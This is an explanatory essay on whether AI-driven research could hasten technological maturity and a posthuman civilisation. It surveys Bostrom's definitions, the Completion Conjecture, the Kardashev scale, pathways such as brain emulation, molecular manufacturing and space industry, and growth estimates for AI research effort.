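# How advanced AI might speed the route to technological maturity and a posthuman civilisation

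## What a posthuman stage and technological maturity mean

Technological maturity is the state of a civilisation whose capabilities give it close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The term comes from futures studies, a loose field that tries to reason about civilisation's long-run prospects. In the same literature, a posthuman condition is a state of civilisation in which basic features of human life, such as lifespan, population or mental capacity, have changed radically, whether or not human bodies have changed. Both terms owe most of their current meaning to the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and ran it until it closed in 2024. Cultural theorists such as Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti use "posthuman" differently, to criticise the idea that the human being is a self-contained rational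 subject set apart from machines and other animals.

If human scientists do all the work, reaching technological maturity might take centuries or far longer. AI systems that do research themselves might shorten this to decades. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how maturity is defined, and Bostrom has defined it in three different ways.

### Three definitions

The earliest definition covered here comes from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or people now alive are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument requires a civilisation with enormous computing power, whatever its members are like, so he defined the posthuman stage by technology.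 A civilisation reaches it once it has most of the technologies that "one can currently show to be consistent with physical laws" and with limits on materials and energy. Because of the word "currently", a well-informed physicist could start listing these technologies today. The definition sets no date, and Bostrom noted that his argument works equally well if the stage is hundreds of thousands of years away.

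Six years later he wanted a description of how people live. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted the long-run prospects of the species into extinction, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, a plateau, and posthumanity. A civilisation has entered the posthuman condition, on this account, if at least one of the following holds:

- its population exceeds one trillion;
- life expectancy exceeds 500 years;
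- a large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum;
- most people have near-complete control over their sensory input most of the time;
- psychological suffering has become rare;
- some other change has occurred that is as large or as profound as any of these.

Bostrom conceded that the list is vague and arbitrary. Some of its thresholds are also closer than they look. A trillion people would be about 120 times the present population, but the population has already grown more than a thousandfold since 10,000 years ago, when there were roughly 5 million hunter-gatherers. Bostrom remarked that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. Under a constant risk of death, average lifespan is one divided by the yearly risk, so a risk of just under 0.2 per cent a year, about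 twice the risk behind Bostrom's figure, would give an average above 500 years. That would take extraordinary medicine, but not spacecraft or machines cleverer than people. The definition does not require changes to human nature either, since a population of a trillion ordinary people would meet it.

The third definition replaced the posthuman with "technological maturity". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses the term for what humanity would lose if its development stopped for good, and defines it as capabilities that afford a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A longer version specifies the maximum "in the fullness of time and in the absence of catastrophic defeaters". A mature civilisation could, for example, send out self-replicating space probes and run human minds on computers. Bostrom uses "humanity"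 to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, so a civilisation of machines with no humans could be technologically mature. A mature civilisation could also be bad, or lack conscious experience; he describes a wealthy and capable future whose machines have none.

Bostrom (2024) still uses the term in *Deep Utopia*, which treats technological maturity as a state in which human nature becomes "entirely malleable". This suggests that maturity would put most kinds of posthuman condition within reach without obliging anyone to enter one.

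### Where the definitions part

A world whose inhabitants live for 600 years and have no industry beyond Earth would count as posthuman by the 2009 list on lifespan alone. The example is meant to fail the other two tests, but it needs a more careful description to do so.

A mature civilisation, however, does not have to use its capabilities. Bostrom specifies in a note that the technologies need only be available, meaning that the civilisation could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. He also expects a newly mature civilisation to start with the resources of one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. A lack of asteroid mines therefore doesn't show that a civilisation is immature. To count as immature, the 600-year world has to lack the *ability* to build industry in space. Even then, it might count as mature under the 2003 definition if spaceflight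 were the only gap, because that definition requires only "most" of the capabilities now known to be possible. The case is clearer if the world's medicine is far ahead of all its other technology.

Two further cases separate the definitions in other directions.

| Civilisation | Posthuman stage (2003) | Posthuman condition (2009) | Technological maturity (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live 600 years; medicine is far ahead of all other technology, and industry beyond Earth is out of reach | No | Yes | No |
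| Nearly every feasible capability is available, but a few billion people choose to live much as people do now | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Everything that present physics shows to be possible is available, but undiscovered physics would allow far more | Yes | Depends on how people live | No |

The "probably not" in the table reflects the last item on the 2009 list. It is hard to say whether a population that could remake itself at will, but chooses not to, has undergone a change as profound as a 500-year lifespan.

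Bostrom adds that a civilisation of superintelligent machines powerful enough to invent and implement the remaining technologies rapidly would already count as mature. On that reading, a civilisation could reach maturity as soon as it had the right kind of AI, before anyone had built a probe. But this holds only if the machines could do the rest quickly. If they had to wait thirty years for power stations, chip factories and slow experiments, the capabilities would not be quickly available, and maturity would come only after the wait. Bostrom puts no number on "quickly", and much of the disagreement about AI and technological maturity is, in effect, about how long that wait would be.

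### Whether the capabilities would ever arrive

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture says that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He offers it as a reason to expect that humanity will reach technological maturity, which a definition alone does not give.

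He illustrates it with a large but finite box, which stands for the space of obtainable capabilities, and sand, which stands for research effort. The way someone pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but the box fills if they keep pouring. Funding choices therefore affect the order and dates in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones are eventually obtained. This is because neglected technologies become easier to develop even while nobody is working on them. Instruments and general understanding improve until a tiny effort is enough to develop what once looked hopeless, or until an indirect route to the same capability turns up.

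The conjecture could be false in two ways. One is that a capability might be consistent with physical law and the available materials, yet too difficult to develop however long people try. A challenge that can be broken down into many feasible steps would take a long time but could still be met, so the obstacle would have to be one that can't be broken down. Bostrom's example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers can neither improve by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. To keep humanity from ever reaching a posthuman condition, such a barrier would have to block every route there, whether through biology, nanotechnology or AI, and Bostrom thinks this unlikely.

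The conjecture would also fail if some important capability depended on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. For example, a certain physics experiment might need a particle collider around the Moon's equator, with no cheaper instrument ever able to do the job, and nobody might ever pay to build one. If all research stopped, the conjecture would still be true but irrelevant, because it only covers what happens if research continues.

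The case for the conjecture is suggestive but not a proof. "Important" and "basic" are undefined, and organised research has existed for only a few centuries, a short record for inferring what it will eventually achieve. Bostrom himself allows that someone might accept the general thrust and look for exceptions. The conjecture also contains no dates, which matters more for the question of speed. Bostrom asks those who doubt some future technology to consider whether they think it is infeasible or only that it won't arrive within 50, 200 or 10,000 years. Research by AI would mainly affect the dates. It might also reduce the number of problems that are too hard for anyone, since a machine may be able to manage a system that no human team can keep in view as a whole, though this is speculation.

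### Judging machines that nobody can build

This assumes that people can tell which capabilities technological maturity includes. The usual way to find out whether a machine is possible is to build it, but that isn't an option here. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his proposals for building products atom by atom, called the alternative "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering".

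Nanotechnology Now, a trade site, describes exploratory engineering as a bridge between science and engineering. Scientists test theories about how the world works, and engineers use the most reliable ones to get predictable results. An exploratory engineer applies those reliable theories to a design that no one can yet build, and works out by calculation or computer simulation how it would behave. Any finding has the form "a device of this sort would achieve at least this much".

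Rocketry is an old example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation showing that the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass with fuel to its mass without. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, and a low orbit requires a speed of about 8. The ratio therefore has to be about 6, before allowing for air resistance and gravity during the climb. Such a rocket is hard to build but physically possible, and the first satellite flew in 1957.

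*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book about devices that build copies of themselves, argues that for now only theory and computation can give us any certainty about a future system for manufacturing with molecular precision. Laboratories cannot examine most of the system's parts because no one can make them yet.

The method is better at showing what is possible than how to achieve it. Bostrom calls it arguably the best way to answer questions of feasibility, but admits that it will not settle every case. The reception of Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* supports his view. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, written by a critic, concedes that the book is careful and that its proposals do not obviously break physical laws. The critic still sees serious difficulties, and wants to compare rival approaches by how easy they would be to carry out as well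 as by what they could ultimately do. Calculating that a machine would work does not show how to build the first one, which takes most of the time.

### The objection that there is no maximum

"Close to the maximum" presupposes that a maximum exists. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, gives the best-known reasons for doubting this. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that problems are inevitable but none is insurmountable, and that human knowledge will never be perfect, so people will always be at the beginning of an infinite process. He also thinks utopia is impossible because values and objectives can themselves keep improving. His view is hard to reconcile with the "solved world" of *Deep Utopia*, or with any picture of a civilisation that has nearly finished developing.

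In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case for a ceiling on growth to the physicist. Patel's argument was that only a finite amount of matter may ever be within reach, that it can supply only so much energy and carry out only so much computation, and that it would be odd if economic output per atom could grow without bound. Deutsch answered that this is a cosmological theory, and that such theories change about once a decade. He guessed that no such limits exist, but added that his outlook does not depend on the guess, because even with finite resources people would still have to choose what to do with them.

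The main reply is that Bostrom ties maturity to what is feasible in production and control over nature, not to knowledge as such. Mathematics, music and argument could continue forever in a civilisation whose factories and computers were already as close to perfect as physics permits. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* sets out what Deutsch calls a "momentous dichotomy", in which any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. If this is right, Deutsch's own principles imply a line between the forbidden and the achievable, and a civilisation can be nearer to it or further away. His position is therefore close to the Completion Conjecture, but he says "can" where Bostrom says "will", since he offers no guarantee that people will solve their problems.

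Still, the reply does not fully answer the objection, because the laws of nature might cap some quantities, such as speed, and let others, such as total computation, grow without end. If achievable productivity has a finite upper limit, maturity means coming within some margin of that limit, though Bostrom does not say what margin. If it has no limit, "close to the maximum" is meaningless. Bostrom expects a limit because mature technology would make most inputs to production interchangeable and reducible to basic physical resources, and the supply of usable energy would then cap output. Present physics makes such a limit more likely than not, but Deutsch declines to rely on present physics.

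Nobody could certify that a civilisation had reached technological maturity, though one could prove that it had not by naming a feasible capability it lacks. Bostrom had already conceded in 2003 that it is hard to be confident in any upper bound on future computing power, because physics has no complete theory and new phenomena might get round currently accepted limits. Lower bounds are much safer because they assume only mechanisms that scientists already understand. The uncertainty about upper bounds matters little for arguments about the next century or two, because the safe lower bounds are far above anything that exists. But that uncertainty makes the 2003 definition, which lists things already shown to be possible, the more practical test of the two.

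### The Kardashev scale

What a civilisation can produce depends on its technology and also on the quantity of resources it commands. Technological maturity concerns the technology. For the quantity, futures writers usually turn to a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, when he was thinking about radio signals from other civilisations. He sorted them into three types by the power they use: roughly that of a planet, of a star, and of a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

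K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Type I corresponds to 10¹⁶ watts, Type II to 10²⁶ and Type III to 10³⁶. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. Its base-10 logarithm is about 13.3; subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives about 0.73.

The scale is logarithmic, with each step of 0.1 representing a tenfold increase in power use, so moving from 0.73 to 1 requires a 500-fold increase. That would take about 310 years if power use grew by 2 per cent a year, or about 45 years if it doubled every five years.

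A civilisation can have a high K without being mature, since it might use 10¹⁶ watts and waste most of it. A civilisation that had just become mature would still have roughly one planet's worth of resources. Since nothing can expand faster than light, Bostrom estimates that it would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could ultimately command. Physical limits therefore allow AI to bring maturity forward by centuries, but they rule out a quick rise to Type III, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across.

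### Compute and research automation

Debates about AI and the pace of research also involve compute and training. Compute is the amount of computation available to train or run AI systems, and it can be measured in arithmetic operations. In training, a developer feeds a system many examples and adjusts its internal numerical settings, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Running the finished system also uses compute, a little for each task. A chip cannot do both jobs at once, so developers have to divide their chips between training the next system and running the current one.

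Compute limits the size of an AI workforce. Suppose a company's chips perform 10²⁰ operations per second and one copy of an AI researcher needs 10¹⁵. The company can run 100,000 copies at once. Doubling its chips would let it run 200,000. A better algorithm that halves the computation each copy needs would let it run the same number on the original chips.

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that human scientists and engineers would otherwise do. It ranges from writing the code for an experiment that a person has designed, to running the experiment and interpreting the results, to deciding which question to study next. Scientists have used labour-saving instruments for centuries, but a person always had to direct them. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, while copying software takes minutes or hours. Bostrom argued that the number of human minds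 running on computers could therefore grow explosively, limited by computing power. The same applies to any AI system that can do a researcher's job.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom accepts that this feedback is real but denies that it is enough on its own. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, and each further one may demand more intelligence and labour. An explosion happens only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and it would have to keep doing so for long enough for civilisation to reach a posthuman condition.

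## The technologies expected to lead to maturity

Machines that design better machines are only one possible route to technological maturity. Bostrom's 2013 examples of what a mature civilisation could do include self-replicating space probes, minds run on computers, molecular nanotechnology and enhanced human biology. Each of these would make some of the others easier to achieve, so they are also routes to maturity. Each still requires at least one step that nobody knows how to take.

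### Machine superintelligence

I. J. Good published his first version of the intelligence explosion in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962). He suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to develop explosively at that point.

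*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its argument starts from a machine far better than people at *all* intellectual activities. A system that was brilliant at most of the work but needed a person for one essential part would still have to wait for that person. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often omit when they quote him.

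Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a single computer, from a large network together with its users, from very close links between people and computers, or from improvements to the human brain. He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which the first three routes need.

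Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be sudden. Natural selection tests a new design by letting real animals live or die, whereas people can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such trials faster still to open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. The analogy works best when the thinker's picture of the world is accurate. Otherwise someone still has to do the experiment, and faster thinking doesn't shorten it.

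Vinge also distinguished between a mind like ours that runs very fast, which he called "weakly superhuman", and one that is better in kind. A dog's mind might never arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran. Weak superhumanity might still be enough to shorten the route to maturity. A thousand years of competent research done in one calendar year could greatly advance technology, even if no single idea was beyond a human scientist.

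Vinge also described what he would expect to see if his forecast failed. Participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how far computers were from the brain's raw power. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand, while most thought parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If that last group was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of chip design. Clock speeds did stall in that decade, but chips kept improving by doing more operations at once. His main sign of failure has therefore not appeared, which removes one reason to doubt the explosion but does not show that it will happen.

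The missing step is to build a system that meets Good's definition, which mainly requires better algorithms, along with enough chips to run them. The AI systems of 2026 carry out substantial pieces of research, including work on their own successors, but people still set the priorities and check much of the output.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would produce an intelligent program by copying a brain instead of designing the program from scratch. Technicians would first preserve a brain, slice it very thinly and scan the slices under microscopes. Software would then trace the neurons through the images, reconstruct the network they form, and match each neuron to a mathematical model of its type. Finally, a computer would run the whole network, connected to a simulated or robotic body.

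An emulation has to reproduce the processes inside a brain as well as the behaviour they produce. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the person's style and opinions, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

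According to Bostrom, the better the scan, the less neuroscience this needs. With a very detailed scan and a great deal of computing power, engineers could copy features of the brain without knowing which of them matter, and might need only slightly more understanding than scientists had in 2009. With a coarse scan, they would have to know what to leave out and how to fill in what the scan missed.

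Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, tried to work out how much detail an emulation needs. They set out eleven levels, from broad descriptions of thinking at the top to quantum interactions between molecules at the bottom. At lower levels, each part is simpler to describe but the emulation needs vastly more computation. Their main assumption is "scale separation", meaning that at some level the finer details stop affecting larger-scale behaviour. Computers have this property, so one can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits, without modelling the currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if the brain is like them, emulation isn't feasible.

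Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of the experts guessed that the cut-off lies somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each part of a neuron. They thought this would require scanning at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if a model of the neurons' electrical behaviour is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. They based that date on trends in computing, not on a forecast of when neuroscience would be ready.

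Scanning has advanced a long way since then. Zanichelli and colleagues compare wiring maps, made from dead tissue, with recordings of neural activity in living animals. Their figures, as of late 2025, show that coverage falls steeply as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Wiring map at the level of synapses | Largest live recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half of all neurons |
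| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million neurons, in the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | About a hundred neurons from one probe |

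Even the small human sample is far from finished. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Checking accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost of mapping mouse tissue by electron microscope. Better imaging and AI-based tracing have cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, and the newest tracing software makes at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds as earlier methods did. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These are probably underestimates at current prices, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

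Storage is another obstacle, one that is well understood but would be expensive to overcome. A scan of a human brain at synaptic resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a zettabyte being a billion terabytes. The best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues report would reduce this by a factor of 128, to about 16 to 22 million terabytes.

The harder problem is that a wiring map does not show what the neurons do. Electron microscopes reveal their shapes and connections, but very little about the receptors and channels that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers can fill some of the gaps by recording living neurons, but light scatters so much in a mouse's brain that they cannot see single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down. They can also record a living brain only briefly, whereas they can spend years imaging a dead one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore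 expect maps of large brains to become feasible long before full recordings do. They propose collecting both kinds of data in worms, fish and flies, learning how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then applying the rule to mammals.

Work on the fruit fly shows how much a wiring map can predict on its own. A team led by Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, built a simplified model of the whole fly brain from its wiring. The team checked 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and antennal grooming against experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were correct. That is impressive for a model that leaves out most chemical signalling and in which neurons fire only when stimulated. But the tests covered only two well-studied circuits, which are involved in a small part of a fly's behaviour.

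Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that emulation needs little understanding of the brain as a whole, only of its parts and how they interact. That may still be right, but understanding the parts has itself proved difficult. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986, but there is still no validated emulation of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so research automation could multiply the field's research effort many times over.

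### Molecular manufacturing

Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random until the right ones react. Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that machines could instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object under construction, so that a bond forms only there. A factory of these machines would repeat this step to build small blocks, and larger machines would join the blocks into bigger ones, until the products were large enough to see, with nearly every atom in its intended place. Such a factory could make stronger materials, denser computers and cheap solar collectors, as well as the parts for another factory.

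A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single device that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to assemble that gram. Useful production atom by atom therefore requires vast numbers of devices, and the only plausible way to get them is for the devices to make more devices.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the scheme impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he raised two objections that became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site, not only the one it was placing, and there isn't room for all the fingers this would take, since they are made of atoms too. The second was that an atom that sticks to a finger well enough to be carried might not come off.

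Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. His devices would hold one reactive group on the end of a tool, and the structure of the workpiece would keep its other atoms in place. Enzymes guide reactions without surrounding every atom, and so does the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells from genetic instructions.

Smalley took up the comparison when he debated Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. He said that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water, since pushing two molecules together does not reliably produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that enzymes were evidence for the principle, not a blueprint for the machines, and that choosing the right reactive molecules and positioning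 them accurately would favour the intended reaction over others.

Smalley's argument about fingers is weak because it applies to a machine that Drexler had not designed. Experiments also count against a general version of it. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of an atomic force microscope, at low temperature, to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone. His question about chemistry is much better, because moving one atom on a carefully prepared surface is very far from having a complete set of reactions that work billions of times in a row with hardly any errors. The US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds such factories would achieve, and recommended experiments.

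As of 2026 no laboratory has a machine that can build a copy of itself in this way, or even a general-purpose tool for placing molecules one by one. The most promising progress is in biology. Drexler's first paper on the subject, in 1981, suggested designing new proteins and using them to build better machinery. Protein design has since become routine, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Designed proteins mostly work in water, so they don't answer Smalley's question, but they may be good enough to build the first tools that work without it. Nobody has built those tools yet, but AI could help researchers choose which to build by simulating many candidate reactions before anyone attempts one in a laboratory.

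### Slower ageing and enhanced cognition

Bostrom estimates that people in 2009 lived perhaps three times as long as their Pleistocene ancestors. Most of that gain came from preventing early deaths. The rate of ageing has changed little, which limits how much further the same methods can extend life.

After about the age of 30, an adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. If the risk is 0.1 per cent at 30, half of the people who reach that age will die before about 78. A medical revolution that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years, because people would reach each level of risk eight years later. Slowing the rise in risk would add more. If the risk doubled every sixteen years, the median age at death would be about 109. Reaching the 500 years on Bostrom's 2009 list of posthuman conditions would require ageing to nearly stop.

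Biologists can slow ageing in mice to some extent. In experiments in 2009, the drug rapamycin lengthened their lives by about 10 per cent, even though treatment began when the mice were old. In 2025 a European team combined it with a cancer drug, trametinib, and reported that mice lived about 30 per cent longer. No trial has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, still holds the record for the longest life.

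Researchers do not know enough about the causes of ageing, and they have no quick way to tell whether a treatment works. A mouse study takes about three years. A human trial that waited for people to die of old age would take decades, and faster thinking would not shorten it. Researchers hope to use chemical markers in the blood or DNA as early signs that a treatment is working, but they would first have to show that changing a marker changes how long people live. An accurate simulation of the human body, which nobody has, would remove much of the wait.

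Cognitive enhancement has a similar problem with time. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by about 11.5 points if geneticists could read all the relevant variation between them. Actual genetic predictors are much weaker, and a team led by Ehud Karavani estimated in 2019 that the gain with those then available would be about 2.5 points.

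Bostrom's 2009 threshold for posthuman cognition, two standard deviations above the current human maximum, would be about 125 IQ points above the average, if IQ is meaningful that far out. At a constant gain of 11.5 points per generation, reaching it would take eleven generations, or about 275 years. Laboratories could shorten this if they could grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, which would let them breed several generations without waiting for each to grow up. Biologists have produced live mice, but not humans, from eggs grown from stem cells.

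Links between brains and computers could enhance people who are already alive, without waiting for a new generation. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence might be much easier than building artificial intelligence, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He believed that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already have got full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. This kind of enhancement clearly works, but it improves mainly because computers improve, so it is hard to separate from AI.

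Implants would connect brains and computers more closely, but they remain crude. The most widely used human implant is a grid of 96 electrodes, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it usually distinguishes well under 150 neurons. A newer probe recorded about a hundred at once for ten to twenty minutes during brain surgery. Devices like these have helped some paralysed people control computers, but none has made a healthy person more intelligent.

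### Industry in space

Launching a civilisation's worth of factories from Earth would be prohibitively expensive, but one small factory could be launched to build others using local rock and sunlight. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. Such a machine needs one part that builds whatever a set of instructions describes and another that copies the instructions. It follows the instructions to build its offspring, then copies the instructions into the offspring without carrying them out, so they don't have to contain a description of themselves. Biologists later found that living cells work in much the same way.

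A 1980 NASA study applied this to the Moon and imagined a seed factory of about 100 tonnes that would build a copy of itself in a year. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts that such a factory can make. A factory with 96 per cent closure by mass would still need four tonnes of supplies from Earth for each copy, or 4,000 tonnes for a thousand copies. The last few per cent are also the hardest to make, because they include computer chips, whose production on Earth depends on suppliers in dozens of countries.

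The most ambitious version would surround the Sun with collectors. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, both then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, calculated in 2013 how long this would take if robots dismantled the planet Mercury for materials. They assumed that:

- half of Mercury's mass is usable, enough for collectors weighing about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, roughly the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick;
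- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power;
- a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet;
- five years pass between mining a piece of rock and having a working collector in orbit.

On these assumptions the job takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving Mercury in the last four.

The arithmetic behind this result is easy to check. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9 kilowatts, of which about 300 watts would go into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so in five years one square metre of collector could lift about 5.3 tonnes. The usable half of that would make about 675 square metres of new collector. Starting from one square kilometre, six of these five-year rounds would produce enough collector to enclose the Sun. The finished swarm would supply about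 10²⁶ watts, which is Type II on the Kardashev scale.

The time needed to build the swarm depends little on most of the assumptions. If the collectors were ten times less productive, it would take about 45 years. The assumption that each round takes five years matters much more. If each round took fifty years, because machines broke down in the heat or a few essential parts were slow to make, the total would be about three centuries. This generation time also has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has ever built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials.

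Armstrong and Sandberg were mainly interested in using the swarm to launch self-replicating probes. They estimated that about six hours of the Sun's output could send probes to every galaxy still within reach. The probes could take billions of years to arrive, so they have little to do with how soon maturity comes.

Present achievements are far smaller. In the best-known test of making something useful from another planet's resources, a device on NASA's Perseverance rover produced about 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. Still missing are full closure, meaning a system that can make all of its own parts, and robots that can run and repair a mine and a factory without human help.

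### How one pathway could deliver the others

Superintelligence and emulation would both supply research effort, which all the other pathways need. Since an emulation can be copied like other software, a single good one could become a large workforce. Bostrom thinks better algorithms might then let the copies run thousands or millions of times faster than a living brain. That workforce could work on protein tools, ageing or the design of a self-copying factory. It could also improve AI, so emulation might lead to superintelligence even if nobody had found a direct route.

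Molecular manufacturing and industry in space would supply physical equipment rather than ideas. Precise manufacturing could provide better chips for AI, finer instruments for scanning brains and light collectors for the swarm. Sandberg and Bostrom expected it to speed up emulation for this reason. They also warned that AI might overtake emulation, and as of 2026 that looks like the more likely outcome, because AI systems already do useful research while scientists are still trying to emulate a worm's nervous system.

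If AI does come first, the other technologies on the list will already have been conceived, but people or machines will still have to section brains, test reactions, follow patients and begin digging on Mercury. Biological change is the least likely to deliver the others quickly, because it depends on human lifetimes and generations. Longer-lived or cleverer scientists would help, but probably too late to matter if any of the other pathways works this century.

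| Pathway | Missing step | Field it most needs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine superintelligence | An AI system that can do the whole of research, including choosing what to study | Algorithms, with chips to run them |
| Whole brain emulation | A reliable way to predict what neurons do from a scan of their structure and chemistry | Simulation |
| Molecular manufacturing | A first set of tools that place molecules accurately enough to build better tools | Simulation |
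| Slower ageing and enhanced cognition | A way to find out what works in people without waiting decades | Simulation |
| Industry in space | A factory that makes all its own parts from local materials and runs without people | Algorithms for the first factory, then energy for expansion |

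## The case that AI researchers could compress a century of progress into a decade

Each of the routes to maturity has a step that researchers have yet to work out, and a civilisation with far more research effort should find these steps sooner. The most detailed argument that AI could supply this effort comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. They claim that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They illustrate this pace by replaying the last century at ten times its real speed. Starting from 1925, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

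### How fast AI research effort is growing

Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide. AI research effort grows hundreds of times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution working remotely. At first AI adds little to the total. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing 25-fold a year. The total rises from 101 units to 129 after one year and 733 after two, when AI supplies about 85 per cent of it.

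The 25-fold figure combines several trends as they stood in early 2025. Each year, developers were using about 4.5 times as much compute for their largest training runs, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Together these trends raised "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers could use the whole gain to run AI more efficiently, so that the same chips would run ten times as many AI researchers of the same ability. The fall in prices supports this assumption. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in late 2022, initially cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words), and by early 2025 a better model cost about 4 cents. The compute available for running AI systems was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying this by the tenfold efficiency gain gives 25.

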